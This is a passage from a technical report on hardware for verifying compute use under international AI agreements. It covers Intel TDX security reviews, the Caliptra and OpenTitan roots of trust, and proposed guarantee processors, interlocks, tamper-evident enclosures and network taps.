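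Only two of the ten issues were memory errors, which a safer programming language can prevent. Most were logical mistakes, which Aktas and colleagues attributed to the complexity of Intel's processors and of TDX itself. They concluded that TDX met "a high security bar", but identified a design weakness. At least four other start-up programs can run with the same privileges as the first loader, so a flaw in any of them could compromise TDX. The team did not review those programs.

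Microsoft's researchers spent four months reviewing version 1.5 of the TDX module, including two weeks on site with Intel, and examined 29 routes of attack. Four of the six vulnerabilities they found were in live migration, a new feature that moves a running virtual machine to another server. One of these could have let a malicious host obtain a correctly signed quote that described the wrong software, and a verifier would have found nothing wrong with the signature or the measurements. Intel fixed this flaw in version 1.5.05.

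Google's second review lasted five months, in the second and third quarters of 2025, according to CRN's *Intel*, a trade-press report. Version 1.5 had added almost 35,000 lines of code to the module. This time the team had a server to test its ideas on, and it found five vulnerabilities, all in the latest production release. The worst could have given a malicious host full control of a virtual machine that allowed migration. The other four could have leaked the module's own confidential memory. According to Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies*, Google also flagged 35 weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. Intel has fixed the five vulnerabilities but left some of the less serious items for later releases.

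Reviewers have repeatedly found flaws in live migration, so no single review should be treated as a guarantee. Microsoft had examined the feature closely, yet Google found a serious flaw in it about a year after Microsoft's report. The reviews make TDX safer, but a verifier should expect the next one to uncover more flaws.

A verifier could avoid some of this risk by rejecting virtual machines whose quotes show that they allow migration. Google said that the worst flaw had not exposed any of its customers because it had never enabled live migration in production, and that customers could confirm this by checking the migration attribute in their quotes. Before Intel's earlier fix, however, the flaw that Microsoft found could also have falsified that attribute.

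A malicious host may be able to exploit flaws in a feature that a virtual machine does not use, because the feature's code is still in the module. Swidowski and colleagues therefore recommend switches that turn features off for the whole server, with the settings shown in the attestation quote. An auditor would also have less code to check for a compute-use declaration, since the verifier is unlikely to need most cloud features.

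### Auditing TDX without Intel's help

Intel published the source code of both loaders and the module after Google's first review. Intel says the version Google examined in 2025 was also public at the time. Outsiders can therefore read much of the code the reviewers read, and can buy a server to test it on. Microsoft has open-sourced its emulator, Cornelius, which runs the module and the second loader on an ordinary Windows computer. It can pause them and check for errors in ways that would be difficult on a real server.

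Google's use of its Gemini AI models gives some idea of how much outsiders could do with the public code. Google researchers asked Gemini to look for one type of flaw in 97 of the module's functions, which took about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports. They spent about three days removing duplicates and false alarms, which left 16 possible flaws. Intel had already fixed nine, and two could not be exploited on current hardware. The other five were new and led to three entries in the public catalogue of security flaws.

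A university or government could repeat this kind of search without Intel's permission. It would have more trouble confirming the results, because some depend on undocumented details of the processor. For instance, Google's team tried and failed to exploit one of the two harmless cases, and Intel then confirmed that the processor's behaviour prevented the attack. Without that confirmation, the researchers could not have been sure whether the attack was impossible or they had made a mistake.

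Published source code is also less useful if the server runs something else. Intel's signature shows that Intel approved the module, but not which source code it came from. With a reproducible build, an auditor could compile the source and compare its hash with the module hash in a quote. Intel keeps its signature in the separate manifest, so it would not affect the comparison. Swidowski and colleagues compiled version 1.5 for their analysis, but successful compilation does not by itself show that the result is identical to the file Intel signed.

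Even an exact match would cover only the published layers. Outsiders have neither the source code for MCHECK nor a readable program file, because Intel encrypts the entire microcode update. Aktas and colleagues objected to this reliance on secrecy and strongly urged Intel to publish the source. Intel told them that it had reviewed MCHECK extensively, but the researchers could not verify how well the checks worked. Almost three years later, Swidowski and colleagues still described MCHECK as undocumented, closed-source and complex.

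The rest of the microcode and the processor's circuits are closed too. Google's first team saw neither, and acknowledged that parts of its review relied on trust. An outsider can test how a finished processor behaves, but tests alone cannot rule out hidden functions.

Swidowski and colleagues suggest that Intel let other organisations write their own TDX modules. A verifier and a declaring party could then agree on a smaller module, without features such as live migration, and compile it themselves. Intel has already reserved a field in the quote to identify who signed such a module. But the second loader that Aktas and colleagues examined accepts only modules signed with Intel's key, so Intel would have to change it. The new module would still depend on MCHECK, the microcode and the silicon.

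### Would a customer's review satisfy a rival state?

Google and Microsoft have good reasons to examine TDX carefully, because they sell cloud services and its flaws would harm their customers. They also published technical details that other experts can check, so a rival state would benefit from this work even if it distrusted both companies.

Their reviews, however, address a cloud provider's concerns, which differ from a verifier's. Aktas and colleagues observe that a provider worried about malicious administrators would not treat an attack through the BIOS as critical if it could verify the BIOS, as Google does with its own security chip. A declaring party controls its own BIOS, so a verifier would have to take these attacks seriously. The first review also left malicious hardware out of scope, and Intel did not design TDX 1.0 to stop someone with physical access from restoring old memory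 contents.

The reviewers may not be independent enough either. Google and Microsoft run large AI data centres, so they could be declaring parties under an international agreement. They would then have helped vouch for the hardware that produces evidence about their own computing. Intel also decided which materials to share in all three reviews, and two of the five people named on the report with Microsoft work for Intel.

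A rival state would probably also object to how long the findings stayed private. Google's researchers developed a working demonstration of the worst flaw in 2025, but the public learned of it only in February 2026. The researchers accepted the delay because cloud providers need months to test and install security updates. During such a delay, American companies would know how to defeat evidence that the rival state was still being asked to accept.

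These reviews also looked mainly for accidental mistakes. A rival state would also worry about deliberate backdoors, and the closed layers would be the obvious place to hide one. Baker and colleagues want verification to work even against states determined to conceal violations, and a review that leaves out MCHECK and the quoting enclave does not meet that standard. The rival state would at least want its own experts to have the access Google had, examine the omitted parts, and confirm that the published module matches the signed one. They would still need a way to check the silicon.

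## Caliptra and OpenTitan, roots of trust with published designs

Nvidia, AMD and Intel keep the lowest layers of their security hardware closed. Two industry projects, Caliptra and OpenTitan, have each published the design of a root of trust, including its circuits, read-only memory and firmware.

Caliptra is a block that chipmakers can build into a larger chip, such as a processor or an AI accelerator. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia started it in 2022 through the Open Compute Project, an industry body whose members share designs for data-centre hardware. The CHIPS Alliance, a group for open chip designs, now hosts the code. OpenTitan is a complete small chip that works beside the main processor. Google developed it with outside partners over seven years, and the non-profit lowRISC maintains it.

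### What Caliptra does

Caliptra has its own small processor, read-only memory, cryptographic circuits and a store for keys that software cannot read. The complete design has about 1.64 million logic gates, about 62% of which handle cryptography and keys, according to *Caliptra 2.1*, a post on Microsoft's Azure blog (Bryankel, 2025). In its specification, *Caliptra*, CHIPS Alliance expects the block to take up less than a square millimetre of a large chip.

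Caliptra starts at the same time as the chip's start-up code and checks the signature on its own firmware before running it. In the original arrangement, called passive mode, the chip's start-up code then hashes each further piece of firmware and sends the hash to Caliptra before running that piece. Caliptra stores the hashes and later signs them together with the verifier's random number.

The store has 32 registers of 384 bits each. Caliptra chains new hashes onto the old ones, as in the toy example of measured start-up. For Caliptra's own firmware, one register records the current version and another covers every version since the chip was last powered on.

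The cumulative measurement would help a verifier check a declaration that covers 90 days. Suppose the company's accelerators contained Caliptra, and the company ran a flawed version of its firmware from day 20 to day 24, then installed a good version without a restart. On day 90, the current measurement would reflect only the good version, but the cumulative one would not match the company's log unless the log included the flawed version. Switching the chip off clears the registers, however, so the verifier would also need evidence about restarts.

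Later versions gave Caliptra more control over the rest of the chip. The dates for versions 1.0 to 2.0 come from the CHIPS Alliance presentation *Caliptra* (2025).

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement and attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Corrections and faster signature checks |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Secure boot and recovery for the rest of the chip; signatures meant to resist quantum computers |
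| 2.1 | Announced October 2025 | Key exchange meant to resist quantum computers; key management for storage drives |
| 2.2 | In development | Loading firmware over USB |

Secure boot in Caliptra 2.0 is part of a new arrangement called subsystem mode. Caliptra previously just accepted hashes from the chip. In this mode, it checks the firmware of a second small processor, which runs the chipmaker's own code, and then authorises the other firmware that this processor fetches.

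### How a chip derives its identity

Caliptra derives its keys in layers, so that each key depends on a secret in the chip and on the firmware that has started so far. CHIPS Alliance specifies the following steps:

1. In the factory, the maker fuses a random secret into the chip in encrypted form. Only Caliptra's hardware should hold the key that decrypts it.
2. When the chip powers on, Caliptra decrypts the secret, derives a factory identity key from it and clears the decrypted copy. The vendor has already issued a certificate for this key during manufacture.
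3. Caliptra mixes in a further secret, which the buyer can fuse into the chip after delivery, and derives an owner identity key. The factory identity key signs its certificate.
4. The read-only memory hashes the first piece of Caliptra's firmware. It mixes the hash and the chip's security state, including whether debugging is open, into the secret from the previous step. The result gives the first firmware its own key, and the owner identity key signs a certificate that lists the hash.
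5. The first firmware does the same for the main firmware. It passes on the new secret and key but withholds its own.
6. The main firmware derives the key that signs attestation reports. The certificate for that key lists the other measurements Caliptra has stored.

The toy function from the start of this report, which squares a number and keeps the remainder after division by 97, can illustrate the mixing. Suppose the secret after step 3 is 21, the first firmware is represented by 12, and the main firmware by 34.

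| | Approved firmware | Main firmware altered | First firmware altered | Another chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret after step 3 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 22 |
| First firmware | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Secret after step 4 | H(2112) = 96 | H(2112) = 96 | H(2113) = 53 | H(2212) = 70 |
| Main firmware | 34 | 35 | 34 | 34 |
| Secret after step 5 | H(9634) = 88 | H(9635) = 54 | H(5334) = 1 | H(7034) = 75 |

Each value in the last row produces a different key, so altered firmware cannot sign with the approved version's key. Anyone could recompute the chain of measurements in the earlier example, but recomputing this one requires the secret it starts from, which should never leave the chip.

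The verifier notices the change because the certificate now lists the hash of 35 instead of 34. The new key alone would not alert the verifier, because the layer below certifies that key in the usual way and every signature remains valid.

Secure boot should already stop firmware that the vendor never signed. The layers matter most when somebody finds a flaw in firmware that the vendor did sign. An attacker who used the flaw to steal the main firmware's secret, 88, could not work back to 96 if the example used a real one-way function. After an update, the main firmware would have a new secret that the attacker could not calculate.

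Caliptra ties attestation keys to firmware. The Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024) defines the industry standard for the basic step. Nvidia's GPUs also tie their attestation keys to their firmware, but outsiders can read the code that does this in Caliptra.

The buyer's secret in step 3 protects against someone having copied the factory secret before delivery. For a compute-use declaration, though, the buyer is the company under examination. A verifier would probably want to be present when the company fuses the secret, and to register the resulting identity itself. CHIPS Alliance warns buyers not to accept an owner identity based on the factory identity alone, because someone who stole the factory secret could use it to endorse a forged owner identity.

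Caliptra can also require its firmware to have signatures from both the vendor and the owner, and its certificates include a hash of the owner's key. The designers intended the owner to be the data-centre operator. If a verifier held the owner's key instead, neither the vendor nor the declaring party could replace Caliptra's firmware without the verifier's consent.

### Where the two designs are in use

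OpenTitan went on sale in Chromebooks in March 2026, in a chip made by Nuvoton. In *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), Google expected the chip to reach its data centres later that year. It is unclear whether that has happened. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, by the German security laboratory Fraunhofer AISEC, describes the chip in one passage as coming "soon" to those data centres and in another as already integrated into servers.

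Buyers can order OpenTitan from a commercial supplier or arrange its manufacture themselves. The second option could interest a state that distrusts American suppliers, although the state would still need a factory it trusts.

The clearest examples of chips available with Caliptra are those that manage servers. Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its server control chips. ServeTheHome, a trade publication, reports that ASPEED's AST2700, a management controller that does none of the server's AI work, also includes Caliptra.

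It has not been established whether any AI accelerator or main server processor ships with Caliptra. Bryankel claimed "broad adoption" in October 2025 but named no product. The CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme for an October summit lists speakers from AMD, Google, Intel, Marvell, Microsoft and Nvidia, but no processor or accelerator that contains Caliptra. Axiado has shown its Caliptra chip working with servers based on AMD's Genoa and Turin processors, but this does not show that AMD built Caliptra into either processor.

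Microsoft's original announcement, *Delivering consistency and transparency for cloud hardware security*, described Caliptra as a block intended for processors, GPUs and other accelerators. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra*, an early industry report, predicted from conversations with engineers that Microsoft and Google would require it in all the computing, networking and storage-control chips they buy for their data centres. A verifier checking the company's 10,000 H100s today would still have to rely on Nvidia's own root of trust.

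### Who has reviewed them

Microsoft hired NCC Group, a security company, to review Caliptra in August and September 2023. Two consultants spent 30 person-days on the review, and NCC Group published their full report of more than 70 pages. According to the report, *Public Report Caliptra Security Assessment* (NCC Group, 2023), they found 26 vulnerabilities, and the Caliptra team fixed all of them before publication.

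This was a short review compared with the five to nine months Google spent on each of its TDX reviews. It also took place before the first release and long before the secure-boot functions of 2.0. CHIPS Alliance says in its presentation that reviewers have audited the circuit design, read-only memory and firmware, but doesn't specify which versions. Bryankel adds that outside firms carry out formal verification and that the project publishes its tests and results with each release. Outsiders can therefore repeat some of the checks, which they could not do with AMD's boot ROM or Intel's MCHECK.

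Published specifications can be unfinished. The Caliptra 2.1 specification still contains notes to its editors, including a reminder to update its fuse table for version 2.0. An auditor who wanted to know how a chip stores its secrets would also have to consult the circuit design.

OpenTitan has had a closer physical examination. Fraunhofer AISEC, working with Google, lowRISC and Nuvoton, tested engineering samples and production chips. The laboratory opened the chips and looked for ways to extract keys or disrupt their operation. It assumed a very capable attacker with physical access, similar to the one a verifier would worry about. The tests led to several hardening measures, but the published account lists no individual findings. The test tools are open, so another laboratory could repeat the measurements.

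Fraunhofer AISEC says in *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)* that it will help the OpenTitan community improve the design before and after manufacture, so the laboratory is no longer a complete outsider. Its help should make future chips better, but a rival state might prefer a reviewer with no part in the project.

NCC Group's review of Caliptra took place under the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, or S.A.F.E., which the Open Compute Project runs. The programme covers closed firmware as well as open designs. A typical review goes like this:

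1. The device's maker chooses an approved laboratory, hires it and agrees the scope.
2. The maker hands over its source code, build files, design documents and threat model, and sometimes sample devices with debugging access.
3. The laboratory reviews the device and gives the maker a confidential report.
4. The maker fixes the findings it wants to fix before publication.
5. The laboratory prepares a short, digitally signed report for publication.

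The Open Compute Project then lists the device as approved. Firms that offer these reviews include NCC Group, IOActive (2026), Atredis Partners, Keysight (*OCP SAFE security evaluation*) and Tetrel Security. IOActive's widest scope includes resistance to physical attacks and, ideally, a review of the circuit design.

Tetrel Security says on its *Open Compute Project* page that makers may publish the short report but that the long one "need not be published". NCC Group could publish its full findings on Caliptra, but a verifier should not expect the same for a closed accelerator. NCC Group also says in its *OCP SAFE how to* that the framework assures customers only that a review took place using a common, standardised approach.

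The people who run the programme also have ties to Caliptra. Open Compute Project's *About OCP SAFE* page lists two people from Google and one from Microsoft as the programme's team, and NCC Group helped to design the programme under which it now sells reviews. These ties don't mean that the reviews are poor, and the 26 published vulnerabilities suggest that this one was a serious effort. But as with the TDX reviews, the companies involved could also be declaring parties, so a rival state would probably want to choose its own laboratory and read the long report.

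S.A.F.E. could still make attestation more useful. Microsoft presents it as a complement to Caliptra. Caliptra measures the firmware, and S.A.F.E. has an outside reviewer give some assurance about what was measured. Microsoft reported that AMD was among the first companies to prototype a published short audit, for its MI300X accelerators. This shows that the process can be applied to AI chips, even ones with closed firmware.

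### An open block in a closed chip

Caliptra's designers argue that openness lets outsiders verify the hardware's security claims. This is largely true of the Caliptra block, but much less true of the closed chip around it, which does the training.

Caliptra relies on the rest of the chip to signal whether debugging is open, store its fused secrets and, in passive mode, supply the hashes of the other firmware. If a chipmaker connects any of these wrongly, Caliptra can match its published design exactly and still sign a false statement.

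To continue the toy example, suppose a chip's closed start-up code loads program 35 but gives Caliptra the hash of program 34. Caliptra signs that hash, and the verifier wrongly concludes that a genuine chip is running approved firmware. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification lists manipulated measurements from the chip as a threat, but leaves the space for a mitigation blank.

CHIPS Alliance advises vendors to ask whether anyone in the factory could put the same secret into several devices. Two accelerators with the same identity could take turns answering attestation requests and be counted as one chip in a compute-use declaration. Caliptra 2.x can generate the secret with its own random number source, which leaves fewer opportunities for duplication. However, the factory's equipment still burns the fuses, and vendors can choose to supply the secret from outside.

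Caliptra does not set up the main processor's protected memory either. The specification makes Caliptra and the chip's own security engine responsible for different aspects of security, with neither above the other. If AMD added Caliptra to a server processor, the AMD Secure Processor could still fill the Reverse Map Table, and Caliptra could report which firmware the co-processor had started. But the flaw that Schlüter and Shinde found affected processors running AMD's genuine firmware, so the firmware's hash would have matched even though the table's protection failed.

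Caliptra also does not monitor the training itself. It handles tasks such as start-up and signing, and its designers excluded high-speed data processing. It could sign a workload certificate that another part of the chip had prepared, but it could not verify whether the company had trained for 20 days or 24.

The designers reply mainly that they kept the block small on purpose. CHIPS Alliance argues that a narrow specification is easier to open, reuse and adopt across very different chips. It also asks chipmakers to use the published code without modification. The founders control the Caliptra trademark and could, in principle, withhold it from a chip that failed to meet their requirements. Major technical questions are settled by a three-quarters vote of the four founding companies, so a rival state would have no say in those rules.

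Subsystem mode addresses false measurements more directly, because Caliptra checks and authorises firmware itself instead of relying on what the chip reports. This leaves an auditor with less closed code to trust. The auditor still has to trust the code in the second processor's read-only memory, which runs before Caliptra's firmware has loaded and has to report any sensitive settings it applies. An auditor would also have to confirm that the main cores have no other way to start. That depends on the chipmaker's wiring, which isn't included in Caliptra's published files.

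Axiado's control chip divides security work between Caliptra and the company's own security block, the Secure Vault. Caliptra measures the Secure Vault's firmware, and the Secure Vault handles updates and recovery. Someone who had read all of Caliptra's code would still have to ask Axiado about the Secure Vault.

The designers say that a reasonably skilled person with physical access to the machine can bypass a separate chip on the board, and that a block inside the main chip is much harder to bypass. This counts against relying on OpenTitan alone for evidence about an accelerator, even if it does well in laboratory tests. But Caliptra's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip's package, and the specification leaves physical protection and factory integration to the chipmaker. The declaring party owns thousands of chips and could afford to open some of them.

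In *Part II*, a report on hardware for verifying AI agreements, Petrie and Aarne (2025) consider the same trade-off. They warn that security functions spread deeply through an accelerator would be hard for outsiders to audit, and suggest putting them in dedicated blocks with open designs. Ansari notes that OpenTitan and Caliptra have both been recommended for this role in a processor that would monitor the accelerator. An auditor would still need to know how the closed chip connects to the open block, and have some way to compare the finished silicon with the published design.

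## A separate guarantee processor in a tamper-evident enclosure

An open root of trust still sits in a machine that the declaring party owns and can take apart. In October 2025, researchers at Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed that they could extract attestation keys from current Intel and AMD processors by attaching cheap equipment to a server's memory bus. The attack also undermines attestation by Nvidia GPUs. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* reports that Intel and AMD published advisories but said that attacks requiring physical access are outside their products' threat models.

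A verifier can't ignore those attacks, because the declaring party controls the building and could sign false reports with a stolen key. As a partial remedy, the verifier could register which processors belong in which data centre and reject reports from any others. A key taken from an unregistered spare machine would then be useless, but one from a registered server would still work. Baker and colleagues also note that cryptographic systems commonly include a way to revoke keys, though somebody has to discover the theft first.

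Other remedies are physical. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. Data centres typically have cameras already. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, but doubt that anyone could defeat those on a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators undetected.

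### A second processor beside the accelerator

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more ambitious response, FlexHEG. Each accelerator would share a secure enclosure with a second, simpler processor, which later versions call the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would monitor the data and instructions entering and leaving the accelerator, check them against agreed rules and sign a certificate of the result. The declaring party could then show that it had followed the rules without revealing its model or data.

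Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, two of the four people behind the proposal, worked at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, which includes Petrie and Aarne's technical report. In the 2024 version, any attempt to open the enclosure would permanently disable the accelerator. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), another part of the study, makes enforcement optional and allows several accelerators to share one enclosure and guarantee processor.

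In his talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) defined the idea as a set of requirements that different designs could meet. One requirement is that owners can trust the device not to violate the confidentiality or integrity of their own systems. To argue that the idea was feasible, he divided it into six smaller problems, but said that not all of them were completely solved.

The guarantee processor would replace the accelerator's own security hardware as the main root of trust. Petrie and Aarne expect it to be much easier to audit. It can be small, it doesn't have to compete on speed, and its designers could publish everything without giving away an accelerator maker's trade secrets. It would also have its own reliable clock, which a verifier needs to confirm running times and ordinary attestation often lacks.

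The designers could start from OpenTitan, or run some of the checking on a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose circuits the user can configure after manufacture. The chip's regular structure might make physical changes easier to spot, and outsiders could audit the configuration.

### The interlock

A guarantee processor that only monitors the accelerator from outside its main data path might receive false readings. Petrie and Aarne therefore prefer to put a component they call an interlock on that path. In the strongest version, all data and instructions have to pass through the interlock. The guarantee processor could then treat the accelerator as a black box, because it would have access to the inputs and outputs and could test the company's account of what happened in between.

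The company's software would declare each operation as the accelerator performed it. The guarantee processor would repeat a random sample of these operations and compare the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest making the guarantee processor powerful enough to keep up with one of the 192 main computing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip. If it spent all its time on these checks, it could repeat roughly one operation in 192.

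A single false declaration would then have only about a 0.5% chance of being sampled. But if there were 1,000 false declarations, the chance of missing all of them would be (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%. At Petrie and Aarne's rough estimate of ten declared operations per second, the accelerator would perform 1,000 in under two minutes. These odds assume that the company cannot predict the sample and that ordinary hardware noise does not hide a false result.

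The interlock could be part of the accelerator chip, its memory or a separate network device. Petrie and Aarne think the most promising place for outsiders to start is the network interface controller, the card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Other companies can make a replacement card, and Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary in its cloud.

A network card can't monitor the traffic between GPUs inside a server. This may be acceptable for a large training run, which has to send data between servers because no single server could finish it in a useful time. The verifier would still have to make sure that nobody had connected the servers by another route. Petrie and Aarne's list of threats includes hidden bridges between supposedly separate clusters.

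The card could also read the accelerator's memory directly, but a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify those readings because they pass through several other components. If the interlock were only on the network card, the verifier would therefore still have to trust some of the closed hardware behind it.

### Counting the operations behind a model

Petrie and Aarne describe how interlocks could count the operations that contributed to a trained model. Whenever one accelerator sends data to another, the sender's interlock attaches a log showing how many operations each accelerator has contributed. The receiving interlock copies any new entries into its own log. If it already has an entry for an accelerator, it keeps the higher number.

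Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to accelerator B. B performs another 1,000 and sends its result back.

| Step | Log at A | Log at B |
|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work | A: 2,000 | Empty |
| B receives A's result | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 |
| B finishes its work | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |
| A receives B's result | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 |

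The total is 3,000. If each interlock kept only a running total, A would add B's reported 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. Even for a million accelerators, the log of separate entries would take up only about 30 MB.

This method could expose a false declaration by the company with 10,000 H100s. If the company trained for 24 days but recorded four of those days as serving, the count attached to the finished weights would still cover all 24 days. That count would be about 1.03 × 10^25 operations at the 50% utilisation in the European Commission's example. The interlock would include the log in a signed certificate when the weights left the cluster. The company would switch each accelerator off and on before a new run so that the count excluded earlier, unrelated work.

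The count's accuracy depends on how accurately each interlock measures its own accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest using the accelerator's performance counters, the instructions it receives or its power use. Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters in full confidential mode, so the interlock would have to use another source or the H100 would have to run in a different mode.

The company could also reset the count by pausing a run, exporting the weights and loading them again as if they were ordinary data from outside the cluster. Petrie and Aarne propose that an auditor inspect large amounts of incoming data, or that the system delay its use. If the rules limited each run to 10^26 operations and delayed outside data by three months, a developer who wanted to reach 10^27 would have to split the work into ten runs and spend over two years waiting.

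The interlocks would also encrypt traffic so that only approved accelerators could read it. This addresses the earlier problem of showing that no unapproved chip joined a run. But Petrie and Aarne warn that someone who compromised one device could use its keys to read or fake messages from the devices that send it data. A compromised interlock might also pass on the weights with a false log. The verifier would therefore want to compare logs from the whole cluster instead of relying on the last certificate.

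### Adding the hardware and changing the rules

There are four ways to add these functions to accelerators, according to Petrie and Aarne:

| Change | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| New hardware built into the accelerator | Best security and access to data | Takes years and needs the accelerator maker's help |
| Separate hardware added later | Works with existing accelerators | Easier for the owner to disconnect |
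| New firmware | Faster to deploy; runs on the chip itself | Hard to audit on a closed chip; the component's maker usually has to sign it |
| Software in protected memory | Fastest to deploy | Cannot stop the owner from running other software |

By one estimate, accelerator makers would need one to four years to build new hardware into their chips. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Separate hardware could be ready sooner, which matters if states reach an agreement at short notice.

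Once the devices were in place, the parties would probably want to change the rules as AI developed. The guarantee processor would accept an update only if enough of the authorised parties had signed it, for example three out of five. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for a complete software update than for a small change to a number such as a compute threshold. An update could also change who approves later updates.

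For verification, owners could install updates voluntarily, because each certificate would show which rules the device had applied. Enforcement would require some form of offline licensing, because an owner who planned to break a new rule could refuse the update. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) proposed such licences for existing chips. In the FlexHEG version, each licence would specify the oldest software that the device could run.

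### Tamper evidence and enforcement

Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient for verification. A state that wants to appear compliant with an agreement has to hide any violation. If inspectors are likely to find a broken seal, tampering risks exposure and a response from the other parties. A state that no longer pretends to comply has no need to fool a verifier.

Tampering on a useful scale would also be a large undertaking. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, completing a run of 10^25 operations within a 90-day quarter takes about 3,200 of them, or 400 eight-GPU servers. The owner would have to tamper with most of these servers without leaving traces, unless it had found a flaw in the software or a way to use one compromised device to hide what the rest were doing.

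Enforcement is harder because the owner may break the rules openly. The other parties would learn of the tampering from a broken seal, but the accelerators would keep working. Petrie and Aarne therefore want a tamper-responsive enclosure for enforcement, which detects an intrusion and permanently disables the accelerator before the owner can remove the controls. Sensors in the walls would need a battery to keep working when the machine was unplugged.

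A false alarm could do more harm in a tamper-responsive enclosure, where it could destroy a working accelerator, than in a tamper-evident one, where it might lead to an unnecessary inspection. A third design would derive the device's secret key from physical properties of the enclosure, such as the electrical behaviour of a mesh in its walls. If someone damaged the mesh, the device could no longer recreate the key or sign certificates. This design needs no battery, but recreating the key may take seconds, which could be too slow to stop some attacks.

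Companies have used secure enclosures for decades to protect small cryptographic processors. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest level of the US government's FIPS 140 certification. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although someone had broken an older IBM device. Petrie and Aarne still think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, and they can't estimate the cost per device.

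An enclosure around a server also has to protect the connections between components. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an attacker might find weaknesses where chips connect to the rest of the system, and might take the system apart and reassemble it without altering the AI chip.

### Thousands of small blocks inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes an alternative to a single guarantee processor. Thousands of small security blocks, spread throughout the accelerator, would each control a simple but essential function, such as directing data to the left or right. Each block would have a usage allowance that starts at zero when the chip powers on. A valid licence would raise the allowance, and each operation the block permits would lower it by one. At zero, the block would stop its function and the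 chip could no longer compute correctly.

Most of each block would be a circuit for checking the signature on a licence. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows up to 40,000 for the whole block. For 10,000 blocks:

10,000 × 40,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5% of the transistors in an H100

To use the chip without a licence, the owner would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. The main design also stores no secret on the chip for the owner to steal, because each block needs only the public key used to check licences.

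This also means the block cannot sign evidence. The allowance limits the chip's work but does not show how much of that allowance the owner used or what for. If the company had licences for 90 days of continuous use, those licences would look the same whether it trained for 20 days or 24. Petrie leaves signed logs of the chip's activity to future work. Blocks that signed such logs would probably need private keys, which the owner could try to extract.

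The blocks would be harder to audit than a separate processor. An auditor would have to examine the layout of the entire accelerator to confirm that no useful computation could bypass the blocks, so the chipmaker would have to reveal its design. Auditors would also need to take apart and scan a sample of finished chips. Petrie expects the hardware to take years to design and manufacture, and notes that a flaw in the blocks could interrupt legitimate work.

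### Network taps and their data rates

Baker and colleagues discuss network taps, which are closely related to the interlock. A tap would record a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers, and the verifier would later compare the sample with the declaration. A tap that only reads traffic can't block it, so the owner may find the tap more acceptable.

The closer a tap or interlock is to the chip, the more of the chip's traffic it can monitor and the faster it has to work. The table uses Petrie and Aarne's figures for an H100. The last column gives their estimate of the computing needed to encrypt all the traffic, as a share of the H100's capacity.

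| Connection | Data per second | Time to fill a 1 TB drive | Computing needed for encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and its memory | 3 TB | 0.3 seconds | About 11% |
| GPU and other GPUs (NVLink) | 900 GB | 1.1 seconds | About 3% |
| GPU and the wider network (PCIe) | 128 GB | 7.8 seconds | About 0.5% |

Baker and colleagues consider taps inside a server very difficult to build, because the links are proprietary and manufacturers package the memory with the chip. Taps between servers, which would handle around 100 GB per second, are more practical. At that rate, a tap on one of the company's servers would receive about 780 million GB in a 90-day quarter. If it kept one part in a million, it would store 780 GB.

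The sample would include some of the instructions sent to the GPUs. The verifier would repeat a few of them on chips that both sides trusted, to confirm that the instructions did what the company said. It would then have to show that the cluster had run the declared program and nothing else, which Baker and colleagues call an unsolved problem.

A tap also can't interpret encrypted traffic without the key. Nvidia's newer systems encrypt the links between GPUs to protect customers, which can make verification harder. Baker and colleagues suggest giving the keys to chips that the declaring party supervises, or leaving this protection off during normal operation. An interlock that does the encryption itself avoids the problem, because it can read the data before encrypting it.

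Baker and colleagues expect external devices to be less precise than records made inside the chip. They consider these devices most useful when the rules can allow a small share of undeclared computing. If the rules allow very little, every AI chip might need its own tap, which would mean millions of devices. One tap per rack would be cheaper but allow more error.

### Delay, heat, repairs and cost

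Encryption could slow the accelerators, but Petrie and Aarne think dedicated hardware could avoid most of the delay. It can prepare the encryption before the data arrives, leaving only a simple final step. If the hardware couldn't keep up, it could authenticate a random fraction of the traffic. Their 3% estimate for NVLink may still be too low as a guide to the slowdown, since encrypting this traffic slowed training by 10–13% in the Confidential.ai test of eight B200s.

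Cooling is a problem because a B200 can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to leave through the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air pass through a metal-coated foam that blocks any direct line of sight. In a liquid-cooled system, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. They describe both as options to explore, and neither is a tested design.

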